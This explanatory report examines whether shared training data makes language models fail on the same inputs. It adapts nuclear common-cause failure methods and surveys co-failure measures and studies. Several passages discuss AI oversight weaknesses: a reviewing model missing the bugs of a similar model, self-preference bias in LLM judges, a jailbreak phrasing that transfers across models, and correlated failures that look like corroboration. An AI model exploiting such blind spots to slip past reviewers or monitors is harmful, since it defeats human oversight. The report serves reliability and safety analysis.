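# Does Shared Training Data Make AI Models Fail Together? Methods for Finding Out and Their Limits

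## Common-cause failure and why shared training data is suspected

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes two or more components fail. Reliability engineers worry about it because it defeats redundancy, the practice of installing extra components so that a system keeps working if one breaks. For example, a basement flood can stop both the main pump and its spare. Language models raise the same concern. Companies have begun to use one model to check another, or several models to vote on an answer, and these arrangements catch errors only to the extent that the models err on different inputs. Many models learn from much the same text, which is a reason to suspect that they often err on the same ones.

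### What a shared cause does to redundancy

Suppose two pumps can each do the whole job, and each is out of action 1% of the time. Their failures are independent if one pump failing doesn't change the probability that the other has failed. In that case the probabilities multiply: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so both pumps are down 0.01% of the time, a little under an hour a year. Having two pumps doesn't guarantee that their failures are independent, because that depends on what the pumps share.

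The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, and IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, contains a calculation built on it. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures assumed to strike its redundant partners too. If each component fails with probability p, then βp of that comes from shared events and (1 − β)p from troubles of its own. Both components are down if a shared event occurs, or if two separate troubles happen to coincide:

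P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.001 to the probability that both pumps are down, and overlapping independent failures add 0.000081. Both pumps are down about 0.11% of the time, or more than nine hours a year. If one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 11%, compared with 1% if failures were independent.

A beta factor of 0.1 is ordinary. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones (2025) writes that common causes typically account for one tenth of all failures. He adds that no amount of redundancy can bring the total failure probability below that of the common cause. As the pump example shows, adding spares soon stops helping much.

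| Pumps installed | All down, if independent | All down, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

The third and fourth pumps add almost no reliability. Using pumps from another maker, on another power supply, would help more because it would lower β, the share of a pump's failures that come from a shared cause.

The formula relies on strong assumptions. It treats the components as interchangeable, with the same p. It assumes that a shared event always disables the whole group, though real ones often disable only two of three components. It also assumes that the remaining failures are independent and that one value of β holds in all conditions. β must be supplied from outside the formula, which doesn't identify the shared causes that contribute to it. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach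 to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, make the same point about a more general model that allows separate rates for two, three or more components failing at once. That model represents the dependence between failures statistically, without distinguishing its sources.

The probability of a joint failure is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. Troffaes and colleagues work through an example with four redundant components and 36 recorded failure events, of which 35 involved a single component and one involved two. From the same records, the estimated probability that a failure event takes out all four components is 0.001 if the analyst starts from specific expectations about such equipment, and 0.025 if the analyst starts by treating failures of one, two, three and four components as equally likely. They rightly call this spread "somewhat alarming".

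Not every joint failure has a common cause. In a cascading failure, one component breaks and its load shifts to a neighbour, which breaks under the extra load. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, gives a 1980 definition that excludes such cases by requiring the failures to result directly from the shared cause and not from one another. The failures need not be simultaneous. In Rausand's example, rising humidity in a room increases every gas detector's chance of failing, but the detectors may fail weeks apart.

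### Root causes and coupling factors

A shared cause of failure, including in language models, has two parts. The root cause is why an item failed. Rausand defines it as the most basic cause whose correction would prevent the failure from recurring. The coupling factor is why several items failed. It is a property that makes them all susceptible to the same root cause. For example, if two pressure sensors read a vessel through one tap and solids plug it, the solids are the root cause and the common tap is the coupling factor. Filtering out the solids would make each sensor fail less often. Giving each sensor its own tap would still allow occasional clogs, but a single plug could no longer disable both.

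In the formula, removing a root cause lowers p, while removing a coupling factor lowers β. According to Rausand, finding coupling factors means looking for similarities, and he lists the usual ones as design, hardware, function, software, installation and maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location. Training data is not on his list but would fit easily.

Training data can be the root cause of a shared failure, the coupling factor, or both. Suppose a wrong dose for some drug appears on hundreds of web pages, and two models learn it from those pages. The false text is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that both models were trained on the same pages. Correcting the pages would repair both models. Training one model on different pages would repair that model and make it somewhat useful again to check one against the other.

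The root cause can also lie outside the data. An attacker might find an odd phrasing that gets a model to comply with a harmful request, and the phrasing might also work on a second model because both learned to interpret language the same way from the same text. The attack is then the root cause, and the shared data is only the coupling factor. In a third case, two models pick up a common human misconception from entirely different documents. The data is the root cause in both, but keeping their training sets separate would not prevent the shared error.

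### How developers make a language model, and where their materials coincide

A pump's failure rate is measured over time, but a model's is the share of inputs on which it fails, such as questions it answers wrongly, bugs it overlooks, or harmful requests it grants. The co-failure rate of a group of models is the share of inputs on which all of them fail. Understanding what could make models fail on the same inputs requires knowing roughly how they are made.

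Developers first assemble a corpus, the text or other data on which a model trains. They choose sources, filter out spam and garbled pages, remove duplicates (deduplication) and decide how much of each kind of text to include. The corpus and these choices make up the data recipe.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, comes next. It starts with a network whose billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set to random values. A program feeds the network passages from the corpus. At each point the network assigns probabilities to what the next piece of text might be, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After trillions of pieces, the network can continue almost any text plausibly and has absorbed much of what the corpus contains, true or false.

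After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further on sample answers, on judgments about which of two answers is better, and on tasks with a checkable result. This post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so a shared failure to refuse may come from quite different material than a shared factual error.

Models trained on the same data also differ because of chance. A random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, sets the parameters' starting values and usually the order in which the model sees the training passages. Two models that differ only in their seed are very similar, but they do not fail on exactly the same inputs.

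Different companies' training data overlaps in at least three places: the public web, Wikipedia and public collections of program code. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, gives away archives of billions of web pages, so developers who want a lot of text have few reasons to start anywhere else. Wikipedia and the code collections are similarly hard to pass over. *Common Cause Failure*, a page in a personal wiki that applies the engineering concept to language models, lists the web, Wikipedia and Common Crawl as sources that different models share. It therefore considers using different models only a partial defence, and says the degree of real independence is unknown. The page is one writer's notes and reports no measurements, but its reasoning is sound within those limits.

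Different models can also share post-training data. Researchers publish sets of instructions with sample answers, and developers of openly released models often reuse the same sets. Some contractors who write such examples by hand supply more than one company. These datasets are tiny compared with the web data used in training, but post-training has an outsized effect on how a model behaves towards its users.

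Models can also pick up the same mistakes from text that other models wrote. A developer can train a model on the answers of a competitor's model, which costs less than paying people to write them, and web crawls now include model-written pages whether the developer wants them or not. Two corpora may have no page in common and still both contain thousands of answers from the same third model, including its mistakes. Comparing the corpora document by document would find no overlap.

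All this makes it reasonable to suspect shared data, but it does not prove that shared data makes models fail together. Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about their corpora, so the overlap between those corpora is itself an inference. Models also have more in common than data. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, attributes shared blind spots to similar data, architectures and techniques together, and nearly all of today's language models are similar in design.

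When models share a false belief, there is a good argument for looking at the data first. A network's design doesn't contain drug doses, for example, so a wrong dose has to come from text. The argument is much weaker for other failures. Language models have been notorious for miscounting the letters in a word, and a likely reason is that they process text in chunks of several letters. That is a design choice, and it would cause trouble on any corpus. Some questions are also hard enough that two models with nothing in common would both tend to fail on them.

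### Where people now rely on models to fail separately

The simplest case is one model judging another's work, which developers call "LLM as judge" (LLM means large language model). Gradient Institute describes this as a typical guardrail in systems already in production. Suppose one model writes code with a serious bug in 5% of tasks, and a reviewing model misses 10% of bugs. If the miss rate doesn't depend on which model wrote the code, 0.5% of tasks end with a bug that got past review. But the reviewer may share the gap in knowledge that led to the bug. If it misses 60% of the first model's bugs, the figure is 3%, six times as high. Testing the reviewer on bugs from other sources would not reveal the problem, because the miss rate there would still be 10%.

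The reviewer may also favour work that reasons in its own style. Gradient Institute mentions this tendency, known as self-preference bias. It can let errors through even when the reviewer has the knowledge to catch them, so varying the subject matter in the training data might not fix it.

If three models vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent. With a beta factor of 0.5 it is wrong about 5.7% of the time, and adding more voters of the same kind cannot bring that below 5%. Voting should do better on questions with many possible answers, since models that are wrong may give different wrong answers and so fail to form a majority. But Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer roughly 60% of the time.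 Agreement that frequent makes voting less effective, whatever causes it.

Some systems let the models discuss a problem before they settle on an answer. One model may then persuade the others of its mistake, so a cascade can add to the common-cause failure. Designers can prevent the cascade by keeping the models in separate contexts, where none sees what the others wrote. *Common Cause Failure* lists this among the defences that a system can enforce, alongside physical separation in a plant. But models in separate contexts still carry whatever they learned in training, and when they agree, an operator has trouble telling whether they are all right or all wrong. The hazard Gradient Institute emphasises most is that the failure of such a system looks from outside like successful corroboration.

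The last kind of reliance is unplanned. Several banks, hospitals or employers each choose a model, often from different companies, and the public benefits from the variety. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's screening model can apply to another employer, which acts as a backup, like the second pump. If the models share the blind spot, the other employers' models will reject the applicant too. A plant engineer can see from a log that both pumps were down on the same day, but each employer sees only its own rejections, so a joint failure of this sort can go on for a long time before anyone compares cases across employers.

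## What an analysis would have to show, and why no standard method exists

Suppose someone compares cases across employers and finds that two vendors' models wrongly reject many of the same applicants. Asking whether shared training data caused this combines three questions that require different evidence, and a convincing answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

### Three questions about shared data

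The general question is whether models fail together more often when they learn from the same data. Researchers can study this with small models built for the purpose. The answer would be an average over many pairs of models and many bodies of data, and it would help a company decide whether a second model trained on a separate corpus is worth the price. It would not show that shared data explains the failures of any given pair, just as knowing that smoking causes lung cancer does not show that smoking caused a particular smoker's tumour.

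To repair a model, a developer needs to know which shared data caused a failure. The analyst starts from the failure, such as a wrong drug dose that two models both give, and looks for the documents responsible. The developer would then know what to correct, but not how much those documents matter overall, since a page of wrong doses may explain three shared errors out of thousands. The contributions of separate documents also need not add up. If an encyclopedia article and a patient leaflet both contain the wrong dose, and either is enough for a model to learn it, then deleting both removes the error. Deleting only one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

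Someone who uses one deployed model to check another needs to know how much of their co-failure is due to shared data. This is the hardest thing to find out, because it depends on what the same two models would have done if they had been trained on different corpora, which nobody can observe. The question is also incomplete until the analyst specifies the alternative, because co-failure might drop by one amount if neither model had seen the shared data and by another if only one had.

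### Comparing four pairs of models

Let S be a body of data, such as a collection of posts from medical forums, and let two developers build models A and B. S can be in both training corpora, only in A's, only in B's, or in neither. Everything else stays the same across the four cases. The analyst also has to decide what, if anything, replaces S when it is absent, because simply removing the forum posts is a different comparison from replacing them with medical textbooks.

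For each input x, let p(x) be the probability that A fails when its corpus lacks S, and let q(x) be the same for B. These are probabilities because chance enters both training and answering. Adding S raises A's probability of failure by a(x) and B's by b(x). Either number can be negative, since S may teach a model something useful. Once the corpora are fixed, the remaining chance events in the two models are separate, so the probability that both fail on x is the product of their individual probabilities:

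- S in neither corpus: p(x)q(x)
- S in A's corpus only: [p(x) + a(x)]q(x)
- S in B's corpus only: p(x)[q(x) + b(x)]
- S in both: [p(x) + a(x)][q(x) + b(x)]

If S acted on the two models separately, its effect on co-failure with both models exposed would be the sum of its effects with each exposed alone. The interaction contrast measures the departure from that sum. It equals the value with both models exposed, minus the two values with only one exposed, plus the value with neither exposed. When these values are multiplied out, every term cancels except a(x)b(x). The interaction in the co-failure rate is therefore the average of a(x)b(x) over all inputs.

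This average is large when S makes both models much worse on the same inputs, and zero when S harms A only on inputs where it has no effect on B. The cancellation of p(x) and q(x) also removes input difficulty, meaning how likely any model of a given kind is to fail on an input, whatever data it shares with others. A hard input raises the chance of joint failure in all four arrangements, so that increase cancels in the contrast.

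For example, suppose that without S each model fails 5% of the time on every input, and that S raises this to 35% on the same tenth of inputs for both. With S in neither corpus, both models fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. With S in both, they both fail on 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of the affected tenth and 1.45% of all inputs, a rise of 1.2 percentage points. With S in only one corpus, both fail on 0.40% of inputs, a rise of 0.15 points, so the two models' separate increases in failure account for 0.3 points. The other 0.9 points are the interaction, which the formula gives as 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3.

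Now suppose that S harms each model just as much but on a different tenth of inputs.

| Corpora containing S | Both fail, S harms the same tenth | Both fail, S harms different tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| A's only | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| B's only | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Both | 1.45% | 0.55% |

In the right-hand column, the interaction is zero, and the whole 0.3-point rise comes from each model failing more often. With S in its corpus, each model fails on 8% of inputs in both columns, so testing the models separately would not distinguish the two cases.

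The table also shows that the share of co-failure due to S depends on the alternative, which therefore has to be stated. Removing S from both corpora would eliminate 83% of the 1.45% co-failure rate, while removing it from one would eliminate 72%. The interaction alone accounts for 62%. The 72% figure is the relevant one for an operator who can replace only one of the two models.

A positive interaction doesn't always mean that sharing S is harmful. In the reverse of the example, both models fail 35% of the time on one tenth of inputs without S, and 5% of the time on those inputs with it. Sharing S then cuts co-failure from 1.45% to 0.25%. The interaction is still 0.9 points, because a(x) and b(x) are both negative and their product is positive. Giving S to the first model removes 1.05 points of co-failure, and giving it to the second removes only another 0.15. The interaction reflects this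 overlap in benefit, so an analyst should report it together with the four rates.

The interaction also differs slightly from excess co-failure, which is the co-failure rate minus the rate expected if the models failed independently at their own failure rates. Two models that each fail on 8% of inputs would both fail on 0.64% if they were independent. When S harms both models on the same tenth of inputs, the excess is 0.81 points and the interaction is 0.9 points. The difference of 0.09 points is the interaction that S would produce if it raised each model's failure rate by 3 points on every input. Excess co-failure leaves that part out because a uniform increase does not make the models fail on the same inputs more often than chance.

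An observer of two finished models sees only one cell of this comparison. Suppose that S has no effect, but a tenth of inputs are hard enough that each model fails on them 35% of the time. Each model again fails on 8% of inputs, both fail on 1.45%, and the excess is 0.81 points. The observer cannot distinguish this situation from one in which S caused the entire excess by looking only at which inputs each model failed on. The content of the wrong answers might help, and so might other models whose training data is known, but more records of the same kind would not.

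The four arrangements require only four models, because either version of A can be paired with either version of B. But researchers would need to train each model several times to estimate the probabilities, which is too expensive for models of commercial size. The product rule also fails if B learned from A's answers, because chance events in A's training would then carry over into B, and the two models could fail together on an input for a reason unrelated to S.

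### How nuclear engineers do it, and what would stand in for each step

Nuclear engineers have a written procedure for analysing common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the electricity industry's research institute published it as *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (NUREG/CR-4780, 1988), and its framework has four stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency issued a shorter guide to the same framework, *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), because the full version took so much labour.

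Analysts begin with a logic model, usually a fault tree, which diagrams the combinations of component failures that would make the system fail. This step carries over easily to AI, because an operator knows which model reviews which and whether a decision needs two votes out of three.

Analysts enter any dependence they understand into the diagram as its own event. At the Surry nuclear plant, for example, they found a way for steam to disable all three lines of the backup system that feeds water to the steam generators, even though electric motors drove two of the pumps and a turbine drove the third, and they gave that mechanism its own term. In the NRC procedure, "common cause" covers only the dependent failures whose causes are not in the diagram. An AI operator could likewise enter a shared search tool or a shared vendor as its own event. Shared training data would stay among the unmodelled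 causes, along with everything else that nobody has identified, and the nuclear figure for common-cause failure covers all of those causes together. Even a perfect copy of the procedure would therefore not show how much co-failure was due to training data.

**Choosing component groups.** Next the analysts list groups of components that might fail together, looking for similarities in design, manufacturer, location, environment, testing and maintenance. Any combination could be a candidate, so they narrow the list by giving each group a deliberately pessimistic beta factor, such as 0.1, solving the fault tree, and studying closely only the groups that affect the result. An operator of several language models can run the same calculation, but has no basis for assuming that 0.1 is pessimistic for models. Jones's typical value of 0.1 comes from experience with engineered equipment, and there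 is no comparable experience with pairs of models.

The IAEA guide usually exempts fully diverse components from common-cause analysis, but it warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. Two language models from different companies fit that warning well, since their training corpora may largely overlap. An engineer can check a pump's parts list, but the leading AI developers do not disclose their corpora. Even for hardware, how to group components is not settled. A later guide, NUREG/CR-5485, describes a group as a set of usually similar components with a high potential for failing together, and NRC staff have since discussed revising the guidance on how to model such groups.

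**Collecting and classifying failure events.** Analysts then read reports of past failures. For each event, they judge how many components it disabled, what its root cause and coupling factor were, and whether it could happen at the plant under study. They have to adapt the evidence, for instance by converting an event at a plant with four pumps into its equivalent at a plant with three. Because joint failures are rare, several countries set up a project in 1994 to pool their records. According to Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, it has run under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency since 1997.

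Language models have the opposite problem. Joint failures are easy to count unless they are extremely rare, but the counts don't show what caused them. A benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, can produce thousands of joint outcomes for two models in a day. A mechanic can open a failed pump and find the solids that blocked it, but a record that two models both missed question 212 contains no such evidence, so the analyst has to guess the cause. The wiki page *Common Cause Failure* is therefore only partly right in giving the lack of historical failure data as the reason the nuclear methods have no equivalent for language models.

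Researchers can be badly wrong when they treat questions that models miss together as a sign of the same missing knowledge, as they often do. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested this reading. Within a single model, independently drawn answers showed no detectable pattern of questions being missed together. A pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass over the benchmark shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. An analyst who coded those errors as knowledge gaps would have sent a developer to search the corpus for missing facts that had little to do with the problem.

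An analysis would also have to define failure. The NRC procedure distinguishes failed components from degraded ones, such as a pump that delivers less than its full flow but still enough. The closest equivalent for an AI model is an input on which it fails only some of the time. A single pass over a benchmark can't reveal such cases. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, kept them in the data by having each of 38 models answer every question five times and comparing all the pairs of attempts. The procedure also notes that the same event may count as a failure at one plant but not at another, because the plants define success differently. Similarly, a benchmark may mark an answer wrong that is good enough for one operator, or mark an answer right that is useless to another.

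Failure records for AI models also lose relevance quickly. Developers replace their models within months, often with different training data, so a joint failure rate for last year's pair describes models that few people still use. Valve failures from the 1980s may still inform a study today because a valve design can stay in service for decades.

The parameters of the alpha-factor model, a common alternative to the beta factor, are the fractions of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. In the worked example, at least one model fails on 14.55% of inputs and both fail on 1.45%, so the alpha factor for a double failure is about 0.10. This value is the same whether S or hard questions caused the overlap.

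A better formula wouldn't help much. The IAEA guide cites two exercises, one European and one Scandinavian, in which the choice of common-cause model was unimportant as long as the data were consistent. Information about causes has to come from the event records, and some nuclear analysts now want to use more of it. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) assesses an approach that explicitly includes failure causes in the parameters. This is the closest the nuclear field comes to the kind of estimate needed here, which would isolate the effect of shared training data. Applying the approach to language models would require failures already sorted by cause.

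**Calculating the result.** Finally, the analysts put the parameters into the fault tree, compute the probability of system failure, and vary their assumptions to find out which ones matter. For AI systems, varying the assumptions may be the most useful part of the procedure at present. If a reviewing arrangement is still acceptable when the beta factor is 0.6, its operator doesn't need to know where the dependence comes from. But an operator whose arrangement is acceptable only if the factor is as low as 0.05 needs evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce.

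### What the literature offers instead

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before large language models. Identical copies of a program share every bug, so one remedy was to have separate teams write the program independently and let the versions vote. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using models to write, defend and test software, recounts John Knight and Nancy Leveson's test of this idea. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, "because people trained alike make similar mistakes in the same hard places". That explanation gives two causes, similar training and hard inputs, and the experiment did not need to separate them to show that the versions did not fail independently.

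Work on model-written code has followed the same course. According to the same paper, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs that coding agents wrote using 23 models, and again found substantial common failure. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming problems and found that a majority vote among five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Both studies measure lost redundancy well, but they do not identify how much of the loss comes from training data, so an operator could not use them to tell whether a model with a different corpus would do better.

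Diversity is still the standard defence against common-cause failures in digital control systems for nuclear plants. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describes it as the primary means of eliminating and mitigating them, but adds that it increases complexity and errors and may not address every source of systematic failure. How best to use diversity and redundancy in these systems remains a challenge, according to the laboratory. Engineers can inspect digital control equipment much more fully than they can a commercial language model.

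In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States write that existing standards and guidance "were not written with AI technologies in mind". They expect the principles of diversity, redundancy and separation to still apply, and they note the potential for common-cause failure when several reactor facilities use the same AI system. They say there are no specific standards for an AI system that advises control-room operators, and suggest that the plant compare existing standards with the new system to find gaps. They give no procedure for determining how independent two AI systems are of each other.

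Research on language models comes closer to the question but generally lists possible causes without establishing which is responsible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey, warns that the large overlap in training data could worsen shared failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes possible shared vulnerabilities in seemingly independent models to convergence in how they process information, which describes the similarity more than it explains its origin. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already settled, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architecture as explanations, and the correlations are consistent with all three.

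Statistical comparisons narrow the possible explanations somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models have more correlated errors if they share a provider or a base architecture, or are of similar size. Models from the same provider may share training data, since a company is likely to reuse its own, but they also share staff, methods and post-training. Tieman and Markou worked from models' outputs because the internals of commercial models are generally unavailable. They used a compression program to estimate how much structure two models' answers to open-ended prompts had in common, and found that pairs with less in common also had less correlated failure on ten separate sets of benchmark questions. The association was modest (a partial rank correlation of −0.216). They say that it does not isolate a mechanism, and that the structure could come from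 a model's weights, its post-training, its prompt or the way it samples answers.

*Common Cause Failure* states that there is no established method for analysing how much shared training data contributes to correlated model failures. One writer's notes are not enough to support such a broad claim, but the regulators' documents and the research are consistent with it. An established method would need an agreed definition of the quantity, a procedure that gives different teams similar results, and a record of getting the right answer in cases where the cause was known. So far, only parts of such a method exist. Statisticians can measure co-failure, and researchers have tools for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, though they designed those tools for one model at a time.

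## Measuring whether models fail together

To measure co-failure, an analyst gives two models the same inputs, marks every answer right or wrong, and counts the inputs that both got wrong. Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 questions. Each gets 680 wrong, a failure rate of 6.8%, and there are 254 questions that both get wrong. Whether 254 is a lot depends on the baseline.

### Joint failures against the product of the failure rates

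If the two models failed independently, both would be wrong on 0.068 × 0.068 = 0.46% of questions, or about 46 in every 10,000. They are actually both wrong on 2.54%, so the excess co-failure is about 2.1 percentage points. For an operator, that means about 208 extra joint failures in every 10,000 questions.

Dividing the two rates gives a ratio of 5.5. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, define this ratio for any number of models and call it homogenization:

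H = P(all k models fail on the same input) / [P(model 1 fails) × … × P(model k fails)]

They had in mind job applicants whom every employer's software rejects, and they used the ratio to test whether systems trained on shared data are more likely to fail the same people. A value of 1 means that joint failures are as common as they would be if the models failed independently, and 0 means that the models never all fail together. They divide by the expected rate because inaccurate systems will often fail the same person by chance.

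The division doesn't make accurate and inaccurate models fully comparable. Two models that fail on exactly the same inputs have a ratio of 100 if each fails 1% of the time, but only 2 if each fails half the time. The ratio also doesn't show how often models fail together, since a value of 10 could mean that joint failures rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. Excess co-failure does reflect how common the added joint failures are, but it can never be larger than the failure rate, so it is small for any two accurate models, even if their failures overlap completely.

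Many researchers use the correlation between the two models' errors, which is the excess divided by √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)], where p and q are the failure rates. It is 0.33 in the example. When p and q are equal, the correlation is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones, which makes pairs of models easier to compare. It does not show how often the models fail.

When one model reviews another's work, the two do different tasks. For that case, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the first model's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. The code reviewer described earlier, which misses 60% of the first model's bugs and 10% of other bugs, has a ratio of 6. The comparison is fair only if the two sets of bugs are about equally hard to spot. If the first model writes subtler bugs than the ones the analyst planted, any reviewer will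 have a ratio above 1.

### Comparing the wrong answers themselves

None of these measures shows whether two models make the same mistake or different ones, although the difference matters for voting. The simplest remedy is to take the questions both models got wrong and calculate how often they gave the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models, found that this happened roughly 60% of the time.

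The rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong should be compared with the rate expected from unrelated models. If a question has four options, two models that choose among the three wrong ones at random will agree a third of the time. But some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 70% of each model's wrong answers go to the same option and the rest split evenly between the other two, unrelated models will agree about 54% of the time. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, so two models could agree every time that happens even if it rarely does.

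Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two kinds of information in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. They start from error consistency, an older measure for comparing image classifiers with people. Error consistency takes the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the most that the difference could have been:

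k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

CAPA keeps this form and changes both terms. A language model assigns a probability to every option, and CAPA uses those probabilities instead of only the model's top choice. For each question, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is

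p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and n is the number of options. The first product is chance agreement on the right answer. The rest is chance agreement on a wrong one, assuming that each model spreads its wrong answers evenly.

For example, suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence. Each is wrong on 20, and both are wrong on 10.

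| Same wrong answer on | Agreement when both are wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of the 10 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 6 of the 10 | 60% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| all 10 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.42 |

CAPA is above zero even in the top row, where the models never give the same wrong answer, because they are both right on 70 questions and independence predicts 64. CAPA therefore mixes shared success with shared failure, and an operator cannot use it to work out how often a pair will fail. Tempting wrong options also raise CAPA, because its baseline assumes there are none. CAPA also treats each answer as a random draw, so two identical models score 0 if every question has two options and the models give each option equal probability.

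Goel and colleagues used CAPA in three studies. In the first, nine models judged the written answers of 39 others to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, with the options removed and no answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate judges resemble accurate models. After an adjustment for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. A judge that shares a model's mistaken beliefs will mark them as correct, though a shared style of reasoning could have a similar effect.

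The second study trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more when the two were less similar (correlation −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap between them). The third study covered 130 models from a public leaderboard and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores, so their answers overlapped more than their accuracy alone would predict. Goel and colleagues say that these are correlations, and that showing causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse.

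### How hard inputs make independent versions fail together

The two models at the start of this section, which had 254 joint failures, have nothing in common except the questions. Their failure rates come from assuming that each model fails 2% of the time on 90% of the questions and half the time on the other 10%, with chance deciding each answer independently.

Suppose two models each fail on 2% of ordinary questions and 50% of the hardest tenth, independently within each group. Each model's overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 6.8%. Both fail on 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.54% of questions, about 5.5 times the 0.46% expected if their failures were independent overall. In 10,000 questions, about 250 of the 254 joint failures come from the hardest tenth. With a third such model, all three fail on 1.25% of questions, about 40 times the 0.03% expected.

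Eckhardt and Lee published the general result in 1985, to explain why separately written programs might fail on the same inputs. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x if someone picks it at random from all the programs that developers might have written. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

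where E is the average and Var the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any other case, the programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even though their developers never communicated.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover two development methods for which different inputs may be hard. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative, replaces the variance. Suppose that each model's hard tenth of the questions is easy for the other model. Both models then fail on 0.23% of questions, half the rate expected if their failures were independent. If separate training corpora had this effect, they would be worth paying for.

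All the measures above will therefore indicate dependence between unrelated models on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. The natural correction is to sort the questions by difficulty and measure within each group. This works in the example, because within the hard tenth the two models fail together on 25% of the questions, as independence predicts. But analysts have to estimate difficulty, usually from the failure rates of other models. If those models learned from the same web pages, a question that the pages made hard for all of them will look inherently hard, and the correction will remove the effect of shared training data that the analyst wanted to measure.

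### Knight and Leveson's experiment, with people and with coding agents

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before being run on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program. The programs had many joint failures, and a later analysis traced most of them to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

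Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the same specification, number of tests and definition of failure, but used coding agents instead of students. Coding agents are language models in software that lets them write, run and correct programs. Five agent systems and 23 models each wrote the program in up to three languages, for a total of 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 initial tests. In the main test, 27 of the 48 never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs.

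At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio of 3.7 understates the overlap among typical programs, because the worst program failed so often that, by a rough calculation from the published counts, it is involved in about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Within single languages, where the expected numbers are smaller, the ratio was between 17 and 155.

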